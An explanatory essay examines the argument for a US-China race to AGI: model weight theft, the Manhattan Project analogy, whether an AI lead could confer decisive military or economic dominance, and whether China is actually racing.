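# The Race to AGI Between States and the Security of AI Companies Against Foreign Spies

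## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. The frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, are trying to build it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China. Many people in AI and in government believe that the first state to control AGI could dominate all the others, and that the companies cannot keep a hostile intelligence service from stealing it. They conclude that the state must step in. Some of them are thinking less of AGI than of superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at the same range of work. They expect it to follow soon after AGI. The states in question are mainly the United States and China.

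### What a frontier company makes

A frontier company's main product is a trained model. Training begins with a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. The company runs the function on enormous quantities of text and code, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, repeating this process an immense number of times. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems and completing tasks. The result is a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. The model runs once this file is loaded onto suitable chips.

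Reaching AGI takes compute, the computing power used to train or run models. In practice, this means data centres full of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. Reaching AGI also takes algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make training or running models better or cheaper. Some authors call these "algorithmic secrets".

Training a model is very expensive, but copying one costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The copy works exactly as well as the original, so a thief skips the research, the failed experiments and the cost of training, though he still needs enough chips to run it. Algorithmic insights are even easier to take, since an employee can memorise them, but whoever receives them still has to train a model. Compute can't be stolen this way, because nobody can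 copy a data centre.

### From fission to AGI

People who worry about AI often cite a famous precedent for scientists keeping a discovery from an enemy state. In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, heard that uranium atoms could split. He had been looking for a nuclear chain reaction for more than five years and saw at once that splitting uranium might produce one, and might make a bomb. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" In March, after German troops had marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back Columbia's results, and prominent British physicists promised their support. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused.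 They doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees, and they needed publications to raise money. Their next paper, in April 1939, helped prompt official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

Secrecy came a year late, in 1940, when Fermi's superior at Columbia persuaded him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got their own measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concludes in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the error "ultimately doomed" the German bomb. Weart claims only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Weart's reading is safer, because the right number would have given the Germans a better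 path to a reactor but still left them a long way from a bomb.

The episode is also an odd precedent for state control, because the state did almost nothing. When Szilard pressed a government committee for secrecy in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. By that summer a committee of physicists was vetting American papers on fission, and the US government's own history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and very successful. But it only had to stop publication, not spying. Soviet spies later got bomb designs out of the Manhattan Project, which the army ran.

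The AI version takes its central term, "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has today. Bostrom gave an example of how a short lead might be enough. Suppose a project needs nine months to go from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project six months ahead of its rival then finishes three months before the rival reaches the self-improving stage. Such rapid progress is one form of what many authors call an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. Bostrom also expected governments to nationalise any project that came close, and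 powerful states to target foreign projects through espionage or theft. He offered this as a forecast of what states would do, and the advice came later.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, set out the full argument and attached dates to it. It argued that superintelligence would bring a military advantage comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that China could compete for it by building more than the United States and stealing the algorithms. Aschenbrenner thought the companies' security was so poor that leaks of the key insights were imminent, and that only a government project could protect the model weights from China. He argued that stolen weights would matter most just before an intelligence explosion, when a thief could immediately use the copied model for AI research, but that the insights needed protection years earlier because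 the companies were already working out the methods for AGI. He wanted a long lead over China partly for safety, since he thought a year or two would leave time to make superintelligence safe and a month or two would not.

### The commission's proposal

Five months later, an advisory commission to Congress endorsed at least part of the argument. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. Its recommendations are not binding. On 19 November 2024, its twelve members unanimously approved the *2024 Report to Congress*, which made 32 recommendations. The first of the ten they considered most important was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI.

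The commissioners recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also recommended that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. Both measures are meant to speed up AI development and would not make models harder to steal.

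The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argues that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies, above all those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power its way. Its findings on AI are less dramatic than its recommendation. The United States led in AI models and total compute, and with its partners in advanced chips, while China was investing heavily with "mixed success". The key findings mention numerous Chinese efforts, some led by the government, to develop advanced models, but they do not mention a Chinese programme to build AGI, which one would expect to see before a call to race against it.

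The proposal nevertheless made a national project a standard scenario. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as one of the prominently discussed paths for AI and compares its scale with that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which took about half a percent of American GDP in its peak years. Congress has also continued to discuss theft. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in June 2026 said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad anti-China measures. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, from November 2026, makes 30 recommendations centred on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The title of its chapter on China's bid to control AI includes the phrase "from Wafer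 to Weights", where "weights" is the term for the file that spies would steal.

### The five premises

Written out in steps, the full argument is this:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. The state that leads in AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A rival state is racing to AGI, or will race.
4. The companies cannot stop that rival from stealing the technology.
5. Only a government can secure it.

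Therefore the state must take a large role in building AGI.

Not every case for racing needs all five. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing in order to attack it. They find four assumptions, none of them about theft: that AGI is feasible soon, that it confers a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or likely to. The commission's case for government money and priority would likewise stand even if the companies' security were perfect. Aschenbrenner's case for a government project, by contrast, relies heavily on the risk of theft.

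Support for the first premise has grown the most since 2024, when it rested largely on trend lines and the claims of people selling the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind putting human-level AI "probably three to five years away". By December 2026 there is much more evidence. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of their research, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. AGI is now hard to dismiss as a remote fantasy. But excelling at problems with checkable answers is not the same as being competent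 at nearly all cognitive work, and forecasts of when AI will reach that level still range from a few years away to the middle of the century or later.

Some of that spread comes from different definitions of AGI. The commission defined it as systems that match or beat humans in all cognitive domains and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what others call superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require AI to be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A weaker definition, which requires AI to match skilled humans in nearly all domains, would be met sooner, but it is less obvious that such AI would let a state dominate the world. An argument equivocates if it uses the weaker definition to show that AGI is near and the stricter one to show that it is decisive.

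### Which premises can hold without the others

AGI could arrive soon without giving any state a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this quite possible, and point out that losing the race would then be much less frightening, because the losers could resist the winner together and might eventually catch up. AGI could also be decisive but fifty years away, in which case there is no hurry.

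Two governments can race toward AGI even if it turns out to be impossible, or useless for conquest, so long as each thinks the other takes it seriously. AGI could also be near and decisive without there being a race, if the rival has not noticed. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped what AGI meant, but argued that they would. His case therefore depended on a prediction that an American crash programme could help make come true.

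How weak a company's security is depends on its buildings, networks and staff. A company can be easy to steal from whether or not AGI is near or China is racing to build it, and the thief could also be North Korea or a criminal gang. The other premises determine how serious the theft would be. If leadership in AI does not let a state dominate its rivals, then the theft of model weights would be a commercial loss and might put a dangerous tool in the wrong hands, but it would not be a decisive defeat for the country that lost them.

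The fifth premise combines two claims, that companies cannot secure the technology and that a government can. It implies the fourth premise, but the fourth does not imply it, because it may be that nobody can secure the technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, states that perfect security is impossible. The evidence that supporters cite most often also gives weaker support for putting a government in charge than the word "only" suggests. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the research organisation RAND found that stopping well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible "without government assistance". Assistance could mean intelligence briefings and help with vetting staff, which is far less than government ownership of the project. The case for ownership needs a further reason to think the government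 would do the job better than a company with the government's help.

Two of the premises are also in tension. If a rival can steal the technology at will, the leader never gets far enough ahead to dominate anyone, so the second premise must refer to a lead that survives espionage. Aschenbrenner would agree, which is why he puts security before almost everything else. *The Manhattan Trap* presents this as a dilemma for a US project. If espionage works, America's adversaries may keep pace by stealing its research. If it fails, they may attack before the US gains a decisive advantage that they cannot copy. The second half of the dilemma has force only if those adversaries believe that leading in AI is decisive, which American advocates of the race have been saying publicly since 2024.

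## Whether leading in AI would let one state dominate the others

Bostrom, as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination". People who talk about winning the AI race often mean much less than that.

A state that wants to dominate the world has to take away the power to deter from every rival that has it. A country can deter others if it can do enough harm to an attacker that an attack isn't worth attempting, and even a country as poor as North Korea can manage this. A large military edge is not enough to overcome it. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger. Yet the United States can't make Russia give way on anything its leaders consider vital, because they can always raise the risk of nuclear war. An economic lead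 is not enough either. The first country to sell AGI might become very rich and set technical standards for everyone else, but its rivals would still govern themselves.

The comparison with Russia comes from Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and later explained their argument on the podcast 80,000 Hours. They argue that between nuclear powers a "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power, so the side that cares more about the outcome and will run greater risks for it tends to prevail. If that remains true, AI could make a state much richer and stronger without letting it give orders to China, Russia or the United States.

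### A century of military research in a decade

Aschenbrenner's main historical example in *Situational Awareness* is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights.

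He then supposes that superintelligence, working as billions of automated scientists and engineers, could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal the two or three decades of military progress that separated the coalition from Iraq.

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts research, and the coalition beat Iraq with weapons it had already built and crews it had already trained. It also bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter the attack. Even then, the victory was limited. The coalition set out to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. Winter-Levy also cites Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States fought for many years and lost despite an unquestionable technological lead.

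Turning research into equipment takes factories and tests, which AI may speed up less than it speeds up thinking. Suppose a weapons programme used to take ten years, two of which went into building and testing prototypes. If AI does everything else ten times faster but can't speed up that building and testing, the programme takes 2.8 years, which is less than four times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the programme would be only five times as fast. Better simulations might replace some of the tests, and Aschenbrenner expects robots to take over factory work, though people would have to build those robots first.

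History suggests that the delays could be much longer. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, spreads into many uses, and brings its full benefits only when other technologies change to complement it. Its main case is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came when they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Armed forces also took decades to adopt electricity. The electric dynamo dates from 1871 and the steam turbine generator from 1884, but military uses of electricity were still spreading between the world wars.

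This history supports both sides, because a technology that spreads slowly can still spread unequally. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies favour states with a strong civilian industry in the technology, and that laggards do not inevitably catch up. In 1904 the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak for its forces to exploit electricity as fully as British forces did. Russian electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. A leader in AI could likewise build a lasting military advantage over several decades, which would be valuable but far short of dominating every other state within a year or two.

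Supporters can answer that electrification had to wait for human engineers to learn the technology and redesign everything around it, whereas AGI would do the engineering itself. This difference would probably shorten the delay a great deal, but officers would still have to reorganise their forces around weapons that nobody had ever used in a war.

### Hacking

A state could use AI to dominate the others with hardly any new factories. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences might be decisive before anyone deploys them widely, partly because they could hack well enough to shut down the armed forces of a state that lacks them. This is one reason he considers it plausible that a lead of "mere months" would be decisive.

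It is unclear whether AI helps hackers more than defenders, and a state under threat would use its own AI to find and repair its weaknesses. Even if the leader could disable most of a rival's conventional forces by hacking, the rival would still have its nuclear weapons and might well see the attack as a reason to use them. Hacking would give the leader a decisive advantage only if it also compromised the systems that control those weapons.

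Nuclear command networks are among the best-protected systems any state has. According to Lalwani, the American network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and mobile command centres. Some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. A hacker would probably need to stay undetected inside such networks for a long time, and couldn't rehearse on the real ones because a rehearsal might look like the start of a war.

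Even a completely successful hack of nuclear command might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order the commander to fire back. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed Britain. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike automatically if it detected that the country's leadership was gone. Winter-Levy still considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, but also the hardest to assess. Hacking might delay a response long enough to matter if the leading state were attacking submarines and launchers at the same time.

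### Outgrowing the world

A state might also become dominant without attacking anyone, a possibility Tom Davidson examines in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). For most of recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, the bigger one stays bigger by the same ratio. Davidson argues that AGI, together with robots for physical work, could change this, because a country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output and so still more labour. Its growth rate would rise as its economy grew.

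Davidson uses the curve Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant, to illustrate how an ordinary lead could become an enormous one. On this curve, a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another. By the time the larger country's output has grown fivefold, the smaller country's has grown by only two-thirds, and the ratio between them is six to one. The equation can't hold forever, because it eventually gives infinite output, and Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

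Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries traded with one another and had the same technology, they would form a bigger economy and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could get the United States there, since a rise in its share on the scale of Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would give it about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already have more than half. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output for a while. The United States, for example, would have to work out for itself how the Dutch company ASML makes its chipmaking machines. But a government that expected its economy to double every year might accept that temporary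 loss.

Diffusion, the spread of technology from leaders to followers, is the objection that worries Davidson most. Copying is easier than inventing, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. AGI might make the problem worse for the leader, because its AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are abroad. American companies, for instance, would compete to sell their AI's services to German manufacturers, and the AI would teach workers in German factories to build advanced robots. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls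 on chips to outgrow authoritarian states.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would become much rarer once AI systems did all the research. Nobody can plant a human spy in an organisation with no human staff, and it should be easier to stop AI systems from leaking than to silence an entire industry. That may be right about research, but secrets could still leak through sales, because a rival can buy a robot and take it apart.

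Even without diffusion, outgrowing the world would take time. Davidson estimates that after AGI the stock of physical capital, such as factories and machines, would double about once a year. If American output grew at that rate while output elsewhere stayed flat, the American share of world output would pass one half during the second year and 90 percent during the fifth. If other countries began growing just as fast a year after the United States, the American share would level off at 40 percent, or at about 32 percent if they began after six months. Davidson later added that AI at the end of an intelligence explosion would be far more capable than the first AGI and might expand industry much faster. He also suggests that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by seizing resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. The lead would have to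 last until the country could get there.

Davidson deliberately leaves out how other states might respond militarily. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet have little ability to make it do anything it strongly opposes.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

The most ambitious route would remove that obstacle by destroying a rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe two ways to do this besides disrupting nuclear command. The leader could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", or it could shoot down whatever the rival fired back. Aschenbrenner expects that a state with superintelligence could do both. He imagines sensors that can find the quietest submarines,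 swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces from within, and robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Submarines are very hard to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Searchers rely mainly on sound, but the ocean distorts it and adds background noise, and modern submarines are designed to be as quiet as possible. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide underwater because neither crew has heard the other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites into a better picture. But the side being hunted could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, and one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single one could be catastrophic. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile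 submarines to remain reliable for the next twenty years and beyond. On the other hand, the US Navy was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, and the Soviet Union was slow to respond, although the tracking was never good enough for a splendid first strike.

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks that crews move between tunnels, bridges and other hiding places. AI looks better suited to finding these trucks, because the United States probably already has far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. If AI narrowed the search area, the United States would also need fewer warheads to cover it. But Russia and China can respond cheaply by putting netting over the roads, building decoy trucks or driving faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

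Missile defence is difficult because missiles travel at about twenty times the speed of sound, the defender has less than half an hour to find, track and destroy them, and decoys cost less than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's. Even perfect missile defences would not stop a nuclear-armed torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a city.

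The attacker would also have to get everything right the first time, because a state can't rehearse a surprise attack on every submarine, truck and silo at once, even if it has tested its missiles. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Ordering an attack would put the president's own cities at risk if the system had missed a weapon or mistaken a decoy for a real one.

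Many academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons in a first strike would be of little use, because the other 10 percent would still devastate the United States. But the American government has long thought it worth being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Strategists call this view damage limitation. A government that held it might feel able to make much stronger threats even without being capable of a flawless first strike. Those threats could still lead to the loss of two cities, and most leaders would need a very good reason to take that risk.

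Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the most concrete reply to the sceptics. He argues that the cost of attacking nuclear arsenals has protected them. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, missile defence would become cheaper than attack. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military equipment by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. The leader could then afford large fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. It could also fire accurate, low-yield weapons that would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which Pimpale thinks would make a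 first strike easier to contemplate.

Pimpale's example requires a bigger fall in cost than he forecasts. The interceptor's price drops a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while a tenfold reduction would only bring it down to the price of the missile, before counting decoys. Even a tenfold reduction looks difficult on his own figures. At the two launch companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research, development and administration make up between about half and 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the companies would also have to cut the rest, which includes welding, assembly and materials, by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale replies that parts are expensive largely because of the research and testing behind them. A device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing can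 cost over $100,000, while its components may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances add to the bill. And a much richer state could afford to spend more on intercepting each missile than its rival spent on building it, so his argument doesn't need the full hundredfold reduction. It shows how a disarming strike might become affordable, but the leading state would also have to keep its lead through years of conspicuous construction.

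### When the United States was far ahead

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, but it did not dominate the world. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor, and thought the public would not tolerate a surprise American nuclear attack.

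The US nuclear monopoly is a difficult case for defining a decisive advantage as the ability to disarm everyone else. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can disable all other nuclear arsenals without suffering unacceptable damage in return. By that test, the United States had one throughout its monopoly, since there were no other arsenals to disable.

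One explanation for why the American nuclear monopoly didn't lead to domination is that it wasn't strong enough. The United States had very few bombs in the first years and had to deliver them with slow bombers, while the Soviet Union had a huge army in the middle of Europe. The other explanation is that the United States could have done much more with its advantage and chose not to. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage by what its holder is able to do, so American restraint doesn't prove that the ability was missing. The case does show that a country can lose such a race without losing its independence. Supporters of racing can reply that one democratic government's restraint in the 1940s doesn't guarantee that the Chinese Communist Party would show restraint with superintelligence. Aschenbrenner doubts that anyone would easily resist the "terrible temptation" to use that much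 power.

RAND uses the 1990s, another period of American dominance, as a model for one possible future. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) draw on existing research and 26 interviews to describe eight scenarios, sorted by whether one actor or several develop AGI and by who gains from it. In "The New '90s", the scenario most favourable to the United States acting alone, rivals get AGI more than a year after the United States does and are years behind in putting it to use. The closest parallels they find are the American position after the Cold War and Britain's early lead in the Industrial Revolution. In both periods the leading country had enormous influence but came nowhere near complete world domination.

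The scenario also depends on AI favouring attackers, which persuades the US government to take direct control of it. The United States then has to manage without much help from abroad and keep the technology from its rivals. In some of the other scenarios, the United States and China end up roughly equal, or AGI spreads so widely that both lose power to companies and other groups. Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for their importance and make no claim about how likely each one is, so the place of "The New '90s" among the eight doesn't imply a one-in-eight chance. They say it is unclear whether leading in AI would bring a lasting geopolitical advantage, because being a fast follower might be enough.

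*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could perform more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to do so. The paper also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a state that comes second can still catch up.

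### How far ahead is far enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the AI race has a finish line, which is usually taken to be AGI. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Progress may be smooth enough that no level would let a state dominate a rival just one level below, though advocates of racing seem to assume that some level would. A state at level 30 might dominate a state at level 15 and still have little power over one at level 29. In that case, reaching AGI first would matter much less than how far behind the others were at the time.

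That distance may be hard to increase. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner's argument that adding data and computing power brings diminishing returns, so the leader has to work harder for each new advance than the followers do to catch up. An intelligence explosion could reverse this, but nobody knows how long one would continue before slowing down.

If progress does accelerate, the leader's advantage in knowledge can grow while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a leader builds AI that makes research ten times faster, and its rival builds the same AI six months later. In those six months, the leader does what would once have taken five years, so the gap in knowledge becomes ten times as large. But the rival now works ten times faster too, so it can cover the same ground in six months and remains only six months behind.

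With a six-month lead, a state that sped up its research tenfold would make five years of progress at the previous pace, which is well short of the 20 to 30 years of superiority that the coalition had over Iraq. To match that, it would need research to run 40 to 60 times faster, or a lead of two or three years at the tenfold rate. If prototypes slow its weapons programmes as in the earlier example, so that they run less than four times faster overall, six months would yield less than two years of progress at the previous pace.

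Some of the routes don't fit into six months. If physical capital doubled once a year, the leader could expand its factories by about 40 percent in that time. Pimpale doesn't expect the cost reductions his satellites and interceptors depend on until the mid-2030s. Hacking fits much better, and so does using AI to search existing intelligence for submarines and launchers, because both are mostly software. But the leader would also have the least opportunity to check that these plans worked before risking the country on them. A theft could shorten the lead further, and a desperate rival might attack the leading project before it finished.

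Winter-Levy argues that the answer depends on whether the leader can turn progress in AI into a usable advantage faster than other states can adapt. If AI went from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, the leader could easily do so. He and Lalwani accept that such rapid progress could change their conclusion about deterrence, although they expect that governments would still take time to test new capabilities, rewrite military plans and decide whether to gamble on them.

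The followers can protect themselves in the meantime without equally good AI, by spreading out their launchers, building decoys and adding warheads. As long as enough warheads would survive an attack, they can go on refusing the leader's demands. But they have to know that they are in danger. Everyone would notice if the leader filled the oceans with sensors or put thousands of interceptors into orbit. The followers might not notice, however, if the leader's software became so much better at interpreting the satellite images and signals it already collected that their missiles were no longer hidden.

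## Whether the United States and China are racing, and what a race does

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a state as racing to AGI when its decisions about advanced AI come mainly from the aim of getting there first. Such a state avoids anything that might slow its own developers, including safety rules, and tries to slow its rivals. In their definition, a race also needs a point at which somebody has won, which here is AI powerful enough to give a decisive strategic advantage. Economic competition between countries isn't a race in this sense, because no level of GDP ends it.

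Ordinary commercial competition can look to outsiders much like a race between states to build AGI. OpenAI may rush to release a model because of Anthropic, without either company thinking about China. Governments also compete over adoption, meaning how widely their factories, hospitals and offices use AI. A country that cared mostly about adoption could do well with models a year behind the best, as long as they were cheap and good enough. All of these contests require data centres, chips and engineers, so a large AI budget is weak evidence of what a government is trying to do.

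### What American leaders say and do

American officials say openly that the United States is in a race. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and in 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The Biden administration was less open about racing, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who spoke privately to senior Biden officials and came away believing that the administration's every move was meant to keep China from winning.

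The companies talk the same way, often while asking for something. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In 2025 Congress considered but didn't pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters said America would lose to China without the ban, and Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who complained that state-by-state rules "will only slow us down". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which fits both parts of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition.

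Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of the talk of a race to technology companies and investors, who gain from light regulation and government support. That is a good reason to check their claims about China, though the claims may still be true.

American policy fits the definition less well than American speeches do. The government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and it now lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. A government whose top priority was to reach AGI first would probably not sell its main rival chips that can train better models, though officials could answer that the sales keep China dependent on American suppliers.

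### Whether China is racing

In July 2017 China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The goal was leadership in AI generally, though people often cite the announcement as the start of the race to AGI. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the announcement also referred to "creating a safer, more comfortable and convenient society".

The spending figures are hard to interpret. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, according to Stanford figures cited in *The Agentic Economy* (2026). These figures leave out state money, which matters more in China, so the roughly twelvefold gap doesn't show that China isn't racing to AGI. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) lists a three-year, $52 billion plan by Alibaba, an $11 billion technology fund from a state-owned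 bank and an $8 billion national AI fund. The Bank of China announced another 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion. Any of this money could go to a race to AGI, or equally to cloud services and factory automation.

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, finds that neither China's rhetoric nor its publicly visible investment and resources show it racing to AGI. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target. The leaders wanted AI to raise productivity and move the economy away from cheap exports, so the government's "AI+ Initiative" promoted adoption. Chinese companies were also giving away some of the world's best open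 models, which would be odd for the state to allow if it wanted sole possession of AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is among American companies.

Most of the evidence from 2026 points the same way. In September, VandeHei (2026) described Chinese officials in *Inside China's mind on AI* as intent on spreading AI through every level of the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of what Beijing wants. In October, Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". But they rely largely on work from 2025, so their judgment is weaker evidence about 2026 than its date suggests.

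In November there were signs of change. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the leaders of Chinese AI companies now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the general approach "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that these companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Four days later, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said the two had agreed to some "joint guardrails" for AI.

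The *Qiushi* article weakens the argument that China isn't racing because its leaders don't take AGI seriously. It doesn't show that China has started racing, since leaders who see AGI as dangerous could respond with more caution. But the article doesn't call for slowing down either, and some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

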